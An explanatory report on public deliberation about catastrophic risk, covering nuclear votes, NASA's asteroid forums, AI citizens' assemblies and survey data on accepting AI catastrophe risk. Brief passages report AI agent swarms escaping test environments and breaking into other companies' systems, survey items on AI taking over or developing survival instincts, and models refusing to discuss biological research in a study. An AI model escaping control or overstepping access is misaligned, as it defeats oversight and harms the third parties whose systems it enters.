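The obvious explanation for the Korean vote is the money already spent. Economists call this a sunk cost and warn against treating it as a reason to spend more. But finishing a half-built plant can make sense even when starting it would not. For example, a plant that costs $10 billion and will produce electricity worth $8 billion is not worth starting. Once $3 billion has been spent, however, finishing it costs $7 billion and still brings in $8 billion. The Korean vote could therefore reflect careful reasoning as well as a reluctance to admit waste.

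Sunk costs can't be the only explanation, because Japan had 50 reactors and its participants still moved towards zero nuclear power. But a 2030 deadline left 18 years to use some of them, so choosing zero did not mean abandoning a new plant.

The scope of the question explains more of the difference between the two publics. When the Koreans considered nuclear power in general, most wanted less of it, and in Japan 62% ended up supporting a nuclear share of either zero or 15%, both well below the share before the accident. On this broader question, the two publics look much more alike than they did in the headlines. This explanation is the best supported, since the same Koreans answered both the narrow question and the broad one, with the same briefing and in the same week. It doesn't explain the whole difference, because wanting less nuclear power is a weaker position than wanting none.

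Loaded wording seems to have mattered less. The South Australian question described the waste plan as an "opportunity", and most jurors rejected it anyway. Japanese campaigners suspected that the government had offered three options to steer people to the middle one, but support for it fell slightly. In both cases people could refuse, and many did. We can't tell what they would have said without the zero option in Japan or the words "if any" in the South Australian question.

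Distrust of economic forecasts is a good explanation for the South Australian result. The state had no need for the waste, so the main benefit was the forecast income, and a juror who didn't believe the forecast had little reason to accept any risk. Distrust doesn't explain the result in Japan, where participants ranked cost below safety, supply and climate. In South Korea the benefit was electricity, which people could judge without trusting a forecast of export earnings.

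The choice of witnesses is the hardest explanation to test, because none of the three governments gave different groups different witnesses. A briefing slanted towards the nuclear industry might explain the Korean vote to resume construction, but then it would be surprising that most of the same people wanted to cut back on nuclear power. Letting each side write its own chapter of the briefing probably also helped the losing side accept the result.

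The remaining factor is trust in the people who would run the technology. Mah, Cheung and colleagues, who studied the Japanese poll, distinguish between distrust of information, of motives and of competence. Better briefing can help with distrust of information, but a more precise figure from a company will not reassure someone who thinks it is hiding its mistakes. Fukushima had just given the Japanese grounds for all three.

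The countries differ in too many ways to tell how much each cause mattered. A cleaner test would describe the same reactor to several randomly chosen groups, telling each one a different completion figure: 0%, 30% or 90%. Another would keep the reactor the same and vary the operator's safety record.

### An asteroid forum in Phoenix and Boston

Asteroids are the closest parallel to a global catastrophe of very low probability, because a large enough one could kill most of humanity but is very unlikely to hit in any given year. In 2014 the US space agency NASA paid for two public forums on the subject, organised by ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy groups. *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) recalls that NASA wanted to hear from people who never came to its events.

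*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98 people took part in Phoenix on 8 November and 88 in Boston a week later. The organisers chose them to resemble each state's population and limited the number of space enthusiasts. Participants received background reading, saw a planetarium show and short films, and sat at tables of six to eight with a facilitator. NASA experts answered questions. The study had no control group, and Tomblin and colleagues warn against treating the votes as the opinion of the American public.

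The briefing could state how often the event happens, which no AI briefing can do. It said that asteroids able to devastate a city strike about once a century, that astronomers had found well over 95% of the "planet-killers" more than a kilometre wide, and that none of these was likely to threaten Earth in the next few centuries. The figures were not entirely consistent, because a survey question put strikes by asteroids 30 to 50 metres across, which could wreck a city, at one every 1,000 years.

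Participants first chose how to look for dangerous asteroids. Keeping the existing telescopes would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, and a larger ground network about $50 million a year. A space telescope would cost up to about $500 million and could find nearly all hazardous asteroids within a decade. The space telescope was the first choice of 88% of participants, the larger ground network of 8% and the existing telescopes of 4%.

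Astronomers had already found nearly all the objects large enough to cause extinction, and the telescope would mostly find smaller ones, so the vote was not really about extinction. It also doesn't show how much people would pay. Participants at 18 of the 27 tables mentioned cost in their written plans, but only three tables' plans asked whether there would be enough money, and nobody had to say what NASA should give up. One woman in Phoenix made a good argument that it would be more wasteful to buy a cheaper system that was less likely to work.

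### Nuclear weapons as a last resort

In the next session, the participants had to decide how to respond to an asteroid heading for Earth. They could prepare people on the ground (civil defence), ram the asteroid with a spacecraft (a kinetic impactor) or use a nuclear explosion. With enough warning, they could also fly a spacecraft beside the asteroid for years, so that the spacecraft's gravity slowly pulled it off course. They could combine methods or choose none.

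Everyone considered a small asteroid four years away. Half then considered one that could devastate a continent, and the other half a planet-killer. The table shows the share who chose each response.

| Asteroid and warning time | Chance of impact | Nuclear | Impactor | Civil defence | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 metres, 4 years | 75% | 57% | 67% | 76% | 4% |
| 25–100 metres, 4 years | 25% | 41% | 62% | 72% | 6% |
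| 500–1,000 metres, 4 years | 75% | 86% | 42% | 61% | 5% |
| Continental damage, 20 years | 50% | 73% | 60% | 43% | 2% |
| Continental damage, 20 years | 10% | 41% | 49% | 44% | 21% |
| Planet-killer, 20 years | 10% | 70% | 48% | 40% | 6% |
| Planet-killer, 20 years | 50% | 75% | 44% | 43% | 6% |
| Planet-killer, 50–100 years | 10% | 39% | 43% | 25% | 15% |

Nuclear explosions were the most popular choice across all the scenarios, which surprised the organisers. Many people resisted using them until the asteroid was large. Some called them a last resort, and a few refused them even for a "planet-killer" asteroid. People worried about a failed launch with a nuclear payload, broken treaties, and radioactive fragments reaching Earth, though the experts had told them that an explosion so far away posed little danger. Support for the gravity method peaked at 48%, when there were 20 years to use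 it.

Probability affected the answers about the asteroid that threatened a continent. When the chance of impact fell from 50% to 10%, support for nuclear explosions dropped by 32 points and the share who would do nothing rose from 2% to 21%. For the asteroid that threatened the whole planet, the same drop in probability changed support for nuclear explosions by only 4 points and did not change the share who would do nothing.

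One explanation for this, simpler than the probability neglect that Sunstein describes, is that the case for acting is overwhelming at either probability. If a planet-killer would kill everyone, even a 10% chance means 820 million expected deaths at today's population. The comparison is also imperfect, because different people judged the two asteroids, and half saw the higher probability first while half saw the lower one first.

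The more serious limitation is that no scenario had a chance of impact below 10%. The forums therefore show how people respond to a probable disaster on a vast scale, but not whether they would treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 differently from 1 in a million. The laboratory studies of insurance and chemical plants are still better evidence on that question, and their results were discouraging.

Support for using nuclear weapons on the planet-killer asteroid fell from 70% with 20 years of warning to 39% with 50 to 100 years. In the longer scenarios, many people wrote that scientists should study the asteroid further or invent something better. They treated waiting as a worthwhile option, which is sensible when the danger is far off and delay does not make it worse.

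Tomblin and colleagues conclude that participants used probabilities loosely, to support a plan rather than to calculate one. One participant wrote that, since no method was certain to work, combining three would improve the chances. Tomblin and colleagues give this as an example of misunderstanding, but it is correct provided the methods don't all fail for the same reason. If three independent methods each work 60% of the time, at least one will work 94% of the time (1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>). Another participant did misunderstand, writing that a lower chance of impact made the chosen strategy "even more certain".

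### Who should be in charge?

People's views about who should protect the planet also changed when they moved from discussing how to detect asteroids to discussing how to stop one. In the detection session, 35% were willing to give private industry a leading role, compared with 10% in the scenario where an asteroid was four years away. Support for an international consortium that included NASA rose from 57% to between 62% and 76%, depending on the scenario. The possible use of nuclear weapons seems to have been one reason, since 26 of the 27 written comments about governance in the four-year scenario were about nuclear weapons.

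Sue Hakala, who took part in Phoenix, told Farooque and Kessler that a company might ask the world, "how much is it worth to you?" She remembers every table wanting NASA to do the job, but in the four-year scenario only 18% voted for NASA working alone, and most people wanted it to work with other countries. The votes did match her worry about private firms. At one Phoenix table that researchers observed, participants feared that a company would win the contract by promising efficiency and raise its price once governments depended on it.

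NASA also asked participants whether a mission it was planning should capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across or pick up a boulder from a larger one. They preferred the boulder by 76% to 24%, partly because they thought the technology would help to defend the planet. The background material had included this argument, and one participant complained that NASA wanted them to choose the boulder option.

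NASA chose the boulder option in 2015, then cancelled the whole programme in 2017. Lindley Johnson, its planetary defence officer, had expected the public to prefer the boulder and said their support was not the deciding factor, though it may have tipped the balance. Jason Kessler, who ran the programme that paid for the forums, said the results were not among the formal criteria, but that senior managers asked for a summary. It is hard to show that a consultation influenced a decision when officials already leaned towards the option participants preferred.

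NASA has not held another such forum. Kessler thinks the first one happened because a temporary programme had money, support from senior leaders and permission to try unusual things. According to Mahmud Farooque of ECAST, other US agencies have since paid for larger forums but have not used them to make decisions.

### What carries over to AI

An asteroid strike could be similar in scale to an AI catastrophe, but nobody makes money from an approaching asteroid, and deflecting it doesn't deprive anyone of a useful product. People's willingness to pay for a space telescope therefore doesn't show that they would give up a medical discovery to slow the development of frontier models. Nuclear power is a better comparison here, because a company or government creates the danger in return for a benefit, and the people exposed to the danger may not be the ones who benefit.

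The evidence about probability is also different. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and revise their estimate of the chance of impact as they observe it, and nuclear engineers can at least start from known failure rates. An assembly on AI would have neither, and would hear widely differing forecasts from people with equally good credentials. Its members might then rely, as the Japanese participants did, on whether they trust the people in charge. That would be reasonable, but they would be judging companies and regulators more than the size of the risk.

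Some of the methods would work well in an AI assembly. ECAST's organisers changed the probability and kept the rest of the story the same, which showed when the probability affected people's choices. An AI assembly could show different groups probabilities that experts give, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% by 2100, in random order. If support for a rule stayed the same at all three, the members could recommend it without deciding which expert to believe. If support fell sharply at 0.1%, officials would know that the recommendation depended on a disputed forecast.

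The Korean vote suggests that governments should ask the public separately about a particular project and about the general direction of AI development. People might let a company finish training a model that has already cost billions, but also want fewer such models in future. A government that asked only about the model in progress could mistake the answer for approval of the whole AI race. It would also learn more by asking before the money was spent.

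## What have public deliberations on AI asked, and what did they find?

The citizens who studied reactors and asteroids considered possible causes of disaster, but organisers of public deliberations on AI have rarely put catastrophe on the agenda. Since 2023, companies, universities and local governments have mostly asked groups of between 11 and about 1,500 people for their views on chatbots, automated decisions, privacy and jobs. None seems to have asked how large a risk of catastrophe people would accept.

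### The latest exercises

In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports samples of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build and use AI systems. Percentages near 50% in the Colorado sample have a margin of error of about 14 points because it is so small.

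The law covered algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, such as who gets a tenancy. It did not cover generative AI, so the participants had no reason to discuss frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a lawsuit that halted enforcement, a presidential order criticising such state laws, and a narrower replacement for the law the participants had studied, all within a year of the poll.

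In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise it. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

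The guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will build agents. The forum treated a task as "high-risk" if it could harm a user's finances or health. The remedy people chose, approving each action, protects that user but would do little about an agent that had stopped waiting for approval. The lab planned a second forum with more companies for 2026.

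The forum's organisers also drew on a survey of more than 1,000 people by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that collects public input on technology. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people already use AI daily but remain cautious about letting it act independently.

### Forty citizens in Switzerland

The 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland gave its members more freedom by letting them choose the issues. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 volunteered for four days of meetings. The organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the final group of 40 would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political leaning.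 University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 38% of the final group.

The questionnaire had also asked what people thought of AI. The organisers could have balanced the group on those views too, but they don't list them among their criteria.

The members heard from experts and two members of parliament on the first weekend and voted on which issues mattered most. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five on the second weekend, then drafted 20 proposals. These include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and more money for sports clubs and theatres so that people keep meeting in person.

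None of the proposals deals with losing control of AI. In the questionnaire, though, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. (The report gives this as 21.3% of all answers. It gives data protection as both 36.4% of answers and 68% of respondents, and 21.3 × 68 / 36.4 is about 40.)

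The main introductory talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, and Swiss and open models. The two politicians talked about digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The worry may have faded once the members knew more, but if nobody made a case for or against catastrophic risk, they had little to deliberate about. They were also writing to Swiss society and politicians, who have little control over companies in California.

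The change of format may explain as much as either. People in the British surveys named AI as a threat more often when they chose from a list than when they had to think of threats themselves, and the Swiss citizens first ticked boxes and then had to come up with their own points. They came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in the preamble to their report, where they called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions autonomously.

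In an exit survey, the members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That is good evidence that nobody felt pushed, but people can't easily notice a subject that no speaker raised. The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. That request is awkward because EPFL hosted the assembly, though the members might have made the same request under a different host.

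### The search for an assembly on loss of control

No assembly on loss of control or superintelligence appears to have met by early December 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for one in their September 2026 essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*.

Other assemblies have met or begun in the meantime, on more local questions. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how their county government should use AI, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in spring 2026 on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, attended by 99 stakeholders rather than a sample of the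 public. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to discuss sustainable and fair digital technology in autumn 2026 (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

*Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes an earlier Brussels jury in which residents discussed an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. In that scenario, the AI was managing the emergency but had not caused it.

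*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) came closest to addressing loss of control. It tested AI representatives that deliberate on a person's behalf, though the people represented in the study were characters invented by a language model. The representatives discussed rules for "swarms" of AI agents, a topic chosen because such swarms had repeatedly escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. In 1,000 discussions, they proposed measures such as human approval for high-stakes actions and protection for whistleblowers within a swarm. They also agreed at the earliest possible moment every time, which people usually don't do when something is at stake.

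To get some disagreement, the researchers switched to a task that involved dividing a budget among four priorities, where giving more to one meant giving less to another. For privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. This time 746 real people took part. Each tried three procedures: joining a discussion with AI agents, being represented in one by an AI agent, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone.

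Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they preferred being represented to leaving it to a single AI. Average satisfaction with being represented was 68% of the way from the single AI's score to that of direct discussion. People also changed their views more when they took part directly, so using a representative may save time but mean that people learn less.

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 budget discussions with simulated people to see what gave a participant more influence, measured by how similar the final budget was to the one that participant wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group decides on 25/25/25/25, 20% of the money has moved, so the similarity score is 80. Simulated participants got closer to what they wanted when they told their agents to write at length or cooperate less, and when their agents spoke later. Another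 53 discussions failed because the AI models refused to discuss biological research. An assembly on catastrophic risk would have to discuss that subject, so it could not depend entirely on AI intermediaries.

### Earlier forums

Meta paid for some of the largest deliberations on AI. Its October 2023 forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, plus 1,108 people in control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The questions included which sources chatbots should draw on, whether chatbots should seem human, and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*). After discussion, participants saw AI's impact more positively, especially those who had known little about it. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes another Meta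 forum on generative AI a year later.

Also in October 2023, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, which the Benton Institute's *Assembling public perspectives on AI* (2023) calls the country's first national deliberation on AI. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) explains that the 40 randomly selected members met online for eight days to discuss AI systems that use health records, search histories, images of faces and government data. "High risk" in the assembly's name therefore referred to these uses of AI rather than to catastrophe.

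The members of Zhang's assembly agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Both conclusions could apply to a frontier model, but the second is hard to apply after a catastrophe because there may be no working courts.

The People's Panel on AI came closest to an official discussion of extreme risks. The British campaign group Connected by Data organised it to coincide with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments discussed the dangers of frontier models, including loss of control. The panel's 11 members attended public events held around the summit, not the summit itself. Their recommendations afterwards included an international body for governing AI and a central role for citizens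 in British policy. The panel's subject was AI in general, and 11 people are too few to represent a country.

In another project, more than 1,000 Americans voted about 87,000 times on statements about AI, most of which other participants had written. Dale, Narayanan and Megill report in *Understanding Americans' Views on AI* that participants considered privacy, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education the five most important topics. Existential risk did not make the top five, though the subject was at least available, since the last slide is headed "Conflict & Existential Risk". The software sorted people into two groups by how they voted. The larger group, with 773 people, strongly favoured regulation, and the smaller, with 273, worried more about government overreach. Both supported accountability and oversight.

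### What 1,000 Americans ranked in June 2023

One exercise, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), did ask about safety in general, and some of its material concerned AI taking over. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 people who matched the US population in age, sex, income and region completed a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" that ended "I want to make sure...". OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results.

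Participants could add their own statements, but mostly they chose between existing ones. The website showed two statements side by side, and participants picked the one that mattered more, a method called pairwise ranking. The 136 statements made 9,180 possible pairs, too many for anyone to vote on them all, so the software combined everyone's choices into a score for each statement. A score of 67, the highest in this exercise, means roughly that the statement won two of every three comparisons.

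The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, yet the top five statements all came from participants. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 330. The organisers' statements evidently lacked something, either in substance or in tone. The top statement was about people fully understanding AI and not relying too much on something they don't understand. The second was that AI should be regulated enough to make it good for society.

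The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared average scores. Human oversight ranked first, followed by public understanding and governance, all above the 11 specific kinds of harm. Misuse ranked highest among the harms. "Advanced AI", which covered systems taking over or developing survival instincts, ranked third among the harms and sixth overall, ahead of jobs, bias and privacy. Concern about heavy-handed regulation had the lowest average.

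The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people care more about good governance than about specific risks, but the format makes this less certain because it favors general statements and statements that bundle several good things. Someone afraid of scams and someone afraid of extinction can both vote for "oversight", but they will disagree on a statement about scams. One of the top five statements was that AI should check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions. Another was only that AI should help people and not hurt them.

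The same caution applies to the statement that AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons", which came third from last with a score of 35. It combines two claims, so people who agreed with the first could have rejected the statement because of the second. It also doesn't fit the question's wording, since people wouldn't want to make sure that AI models are dangerous. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that Americans thought the danger was small.

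### The statement that organisers took out

One participant wrote, "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." The organisers removed this statement from the vote because they could not act on it. They also removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but this statement clearly answered the question.

Their reason follows from their purpose, which was to find out which harms researchers should develop tests for. No test follows from "don't build it". But they didn't apply that purpose to everything. They acknowledge that the top concerns went beyond testing, and they responded with broader governance recommendations. A company could also act on a demand to stop, even if it is unlikely to.

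We can't tell how the statement would have scored. It might have finished near the bottom, next to the one about nuclear weapons. But its removal meant that people could ask only for AI to be built more safely. The invitation may already have put off some opponents, because it said that the project's researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values.

### Why a ranking can't measure risk

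In pairwise ranking, people choose between two statements at a time, which they find easier than scoring 136 of them. It also prevents them from calling everything a top priority, and newcomers can add ideas that the organisers overlooked. But it shows only the order of people's concerns and the rough distance between them.

A standard model of such votes, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, shows why. It gives each statement a strength *s*, and the chance that statement A beats statement B is:

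*s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

If oversight has a strength of 2 and misuse a strength of 1, oversight wins two thirds of the time. The same is true if their strengths are 2,000 and 1,000. A country that is very worried about every AI issue could therefore produce the same scores as one that is only mildly worried.

Like the polls that asked people to name threats, the votes don't show how probable people think each danger is or what risk they would accept. To learn what risk they would accept, organisers would have to ask about a particular risk and allow "no" as an answer.

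Budgeting exercises have the same limitation. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment decided how to divide the safety money among four aims, but not whether the activity that made the spending necessary should go ahead.

The 2023 exercise ended with a discussion between OpenAI and six participants, whom the organisers chose from the first few who expressed interest. They talked mostly about relying too much on AI. One participant compared this to satellite navigation, which has stopped people from memorising routes. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation but didn't mention the statements about AI taking over.

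### Rules for how models behave

Some exercises have influenced AI models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model to follow them. Landemore reports that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than the company's standard model. But a small internal team, with help from Claude and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025 it compared the judgements of about 1,000 people with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules.

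The public is well suited to writing rules of conduct for chatbots. People can read two answers, say which is better and explain why, and the company can change a rule the following month if it turns out badly. A decision to accept a catastrophic risk can't be corrected that way.

A rule also works only if the model follows it. Almost everyone would vote for "never try to escape human control", so a company would learn nothing new from a public vote on it. Experts disagree about whether advanced models will obey such a rule, and people need to decide whether to train such a model before anyone knows if it will obey. The swarms that escaped their test environments suggest that the doubt is reasonable.

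### What participants asked for, and how learning changed their minds

Across these exercises, people repeatedly wanted someone other than the developer to be in charge. The Swiss participants wanted an independent audit body, Zhang's participants wanted courts and agencies to assign blame, and oversight came first in the 2023 ranking. People also wanted humans to approve important actions, clear labels on what AI has made, and better public education about how AI works. These requests came from exercises with different formats in several countries, so they probably don't depend on any one questionnaire.

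These findings are less informative about tail risk, because people can want independent audits whether they think catastrophe is impossible or likely. The Swiss members wanted audits to check ethics and good practice, not whether a model could escape. Still, outside testing of dangerous capabilities seems close to what people have asked for, and organisers could reasonably present it to an assembly as one option.

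Learning about AI usually made people view it more favourably. Positive views rose in Meta's 2023 forum, and members of the Swiss assembly reported a more favourable view at the end of their four days. In a deliberative poll on AI in the public sector, which Stanford CDDRL also describes, people became more supportive of using AI to help decide where refugees should live, who should join a welfare-to-work programme and who should get parole. Of the three studies, only the Swiss assembly had no control group.

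The participants had learned about particular uses of AI with visible benefits, so their responses don't show that informed people worry less about catastrophe. People who attended the Harvard lecture on extinction became more alarmed. Newcomers changed their views most both at Harvard and in Meta's forum, but in opposite directions, which suggests that what people hear matters more than whether they learn about AI at all. A briefing on frontier models would have to cover both the benefits and the chance of disaster, and no deliberation has yet shown which way that would shift people's views.

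### How far organisers have put the tail-risk question

The table lists the main exercises in order of date, leaving out the undated vote on statements.

| Exercise | Who ran or backed it | Participants | Subject | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of statements, June 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, OpenAI | 1,000 Americans | Priorities for making AI safe | 10 of 136 statements on "advanced AI" |
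| Community forum, October 2023 | Meta, Stanford | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots should behave | No |
| Public Assembly on High Risk AI, October 2023 | Zhang, Center for New Democratic Processes | 40 US residents | Health, search, faces, government data | No |
| People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 members of the public | AI in general | Not singled out |
| National deliberation, October 2025 | Stanford | 202 people across the US, 52 from Colorado | A state law on predictive algorithms | No |
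| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | Stanford, six companies | 503 people in the US and India | Uses and limits of AI agents | No |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, University of Geneva | 40 citizens | Open, chosen by members | In the prior survey, but in no proposal |
| Snohomish County assembly | New America, Civic Genius, the county | 40 residents | AI in county government | No |
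| Budget experiment, 2026 | Google DeepMind, University of Chicago | 746 people | Dividing a safety budget | No, except among simulated people |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more of these events than anyone else. *Understanding AI Adoption* lists the lab's earlier work on technology, which also includes polls on AI in schools, online information in Taiwan and internet governance, but none of the listed titles mentions catastrophe.

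Most organisers had good reasons for their choice of subject. A county government can decide whether its staff may use a chatbot, and Meta can change how its own chatbot talks. Neither can do much alone to prevent extinction, and people are more willing to spend a weekend deliberating if someone can act on what they say. National governments are better placed to ask about catastrophe, but they have mostly relied on open invitations to comment. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared such consultations on AI risk in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Fewer than 1% of people responded, and the three governments made little effort to reach a wide range of people or respond to their comments.

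Among these exercises, the one in June 2023 is therefore still the closest that a large, representative group has come to considering low-probability catastrophic AI risks. Participants compared ten statements about advanced AI with others about scams, jobs and bias. They had no briefing or discussion, and most of today's frontier models did not yet exist.

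## How much catastrophic risk will people accept?

Organisers of public deliberations on AI have not asked how much catastrophic risk people will accept, but a few survey researchers have. Their respondents answered alone and without a briefing, so the results show raw opinion rather than informed judgement. These surveys are still the closest anyone has come to measuring the public's tolerance for AI risk.

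### What 933 Australians said

Researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians about several trade-offs in their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% expected AI systems to "meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation". To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. About half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe "in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years".

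The researchers compiled their technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). So the Australians answered long before the warnings of September 2026, which may have raised the American figures.

Support for the ten-year delay is easy to defend by counting lives. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, lowering its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves about 37 million expected lives. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert thought rapid AI progress would lead to about 1.1 million fewer deaths from three major diseases in 2050 than slow progress. If every year of delay led to that many extra deaths, there would be 11 million over ten years and 55 million over 50 years. On these figures, a delay saves lives overall only if it is shorter than about 34 years,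 the break-even point. Counting AI's other benefits would shorten the break-even delay, and counting a chance of extinction would greatly lengthen it.

The question also assumed that the delay would work, but in practice someone has to use the ten years to make AI safer. If the delay has only a 20% chance of achieving the tenfold reduction, and otherwise does nothing, it saves about 7 million expected lives and loses 11 million. A person could therefore consistently support the delay in the survey and oppose a real one.

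The refusal of a 1% risk is harder to explain by comparing the expected years of life gained and lost. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and cares only about living longer. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten is a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which shortens this person's life expectancy by about two weeks. The bargain offers 20 extra years. Even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, this person should accept any risk up to one in three, because a one-third chance of losing 40 years balances a two-thirds chance of gaining 20.

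So the people who refused probably had other reasons. They may have objected to risking the lives of other people or later generations. They may not have wanted an extra 20 years. Or they may not have believed the offer, since only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Researchers could test the last explanation by offering the same bargain with a different organisation in charge, such as a public laboratory under international inspection. If many more people accepted, that would suggest the original refusals reflected distrust of companies more than unwillingness to take the risk.

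### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

Noetel says that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, and 30,000 times riskier if AI experts are right. Noetel puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year, so the lower figure means about 600,000 deaths a year, equivalent to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

The forecasts that Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, in line with the medians of the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. But a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, averaged over the 75 years to 2100, produces a much smaller number:

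0.02 × 820 million / 75 ≈ 219,000 expected deaths a year.

That is about 1,500 times aviation's toll. The missing deaths probably come from extinction. A catastrophe kills *at least* a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would kill everyone. Their full estimate for catastrophe was 2.13%, which leaves 1.75% for catastrophes that some people survive. Counting the two separately gives:

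(0.0038 × 8.2 billion + 0.0175 × 820 million) / 75 ≈ 607,000 expected deaths a year.

This is almost exactly 4,000 times 150. The same calculation with the experts' figures, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, gives 4.3 million deaths a year, or about 28,000 times aviation's toll. The researchers probably used this assumption, since it comes close to both published ratios.

Including extinction is more realistic than assuming that every catastrophe would kill exactly a tenth of humanity. But about two thirds of the deaths used to calculate the 4,000 figure then depend on the 0.38% estimated chance of extinction, which is harder to test than almost any other number in the calculation. The college graduates who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million implied fewer than four expected deaths a year from that cause, about a fortieth of the number aviation causes.

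The aviation figure also varies from year to year. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies*, which draws on Flight Safety Foundation data, reports 268 deaths in airliner accidents in 2024. In 2025 accidents killed more than 400 people on board and 33 on the ground. Using the 2025 toll reduces the ratio from 4,000 to about 1,400, so an average over many years is a fairer basis for comparison.

### One flight against 75 years

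Noetel also describes aviation's safety as a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. Comparing that figure with a 2% risk from AI by 2100 misleadingly makes AI look 600,000 times worse. The flight figure is one passenger's chance of dying during a few hours of travel, while the AI forecast is the chance, over 75 years, of an event that most people might survive.

A fair comparison needs a common unit, and several are reasonable. The table uses a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, except in the second row, which includes extinction.

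| What is compared | AI | Aviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 against death on one flight | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, including extinction | 607,000 | 150 | 4,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 219,000 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Expected deaths a year, with aviation's 2025 toll | 219,000 | about 433 | 500 |
| One person's risk by 2100, taking two flights a year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200,000 | 400 |
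| One person's risk by 2100, taking 100 flights a year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4,000 | 8 |

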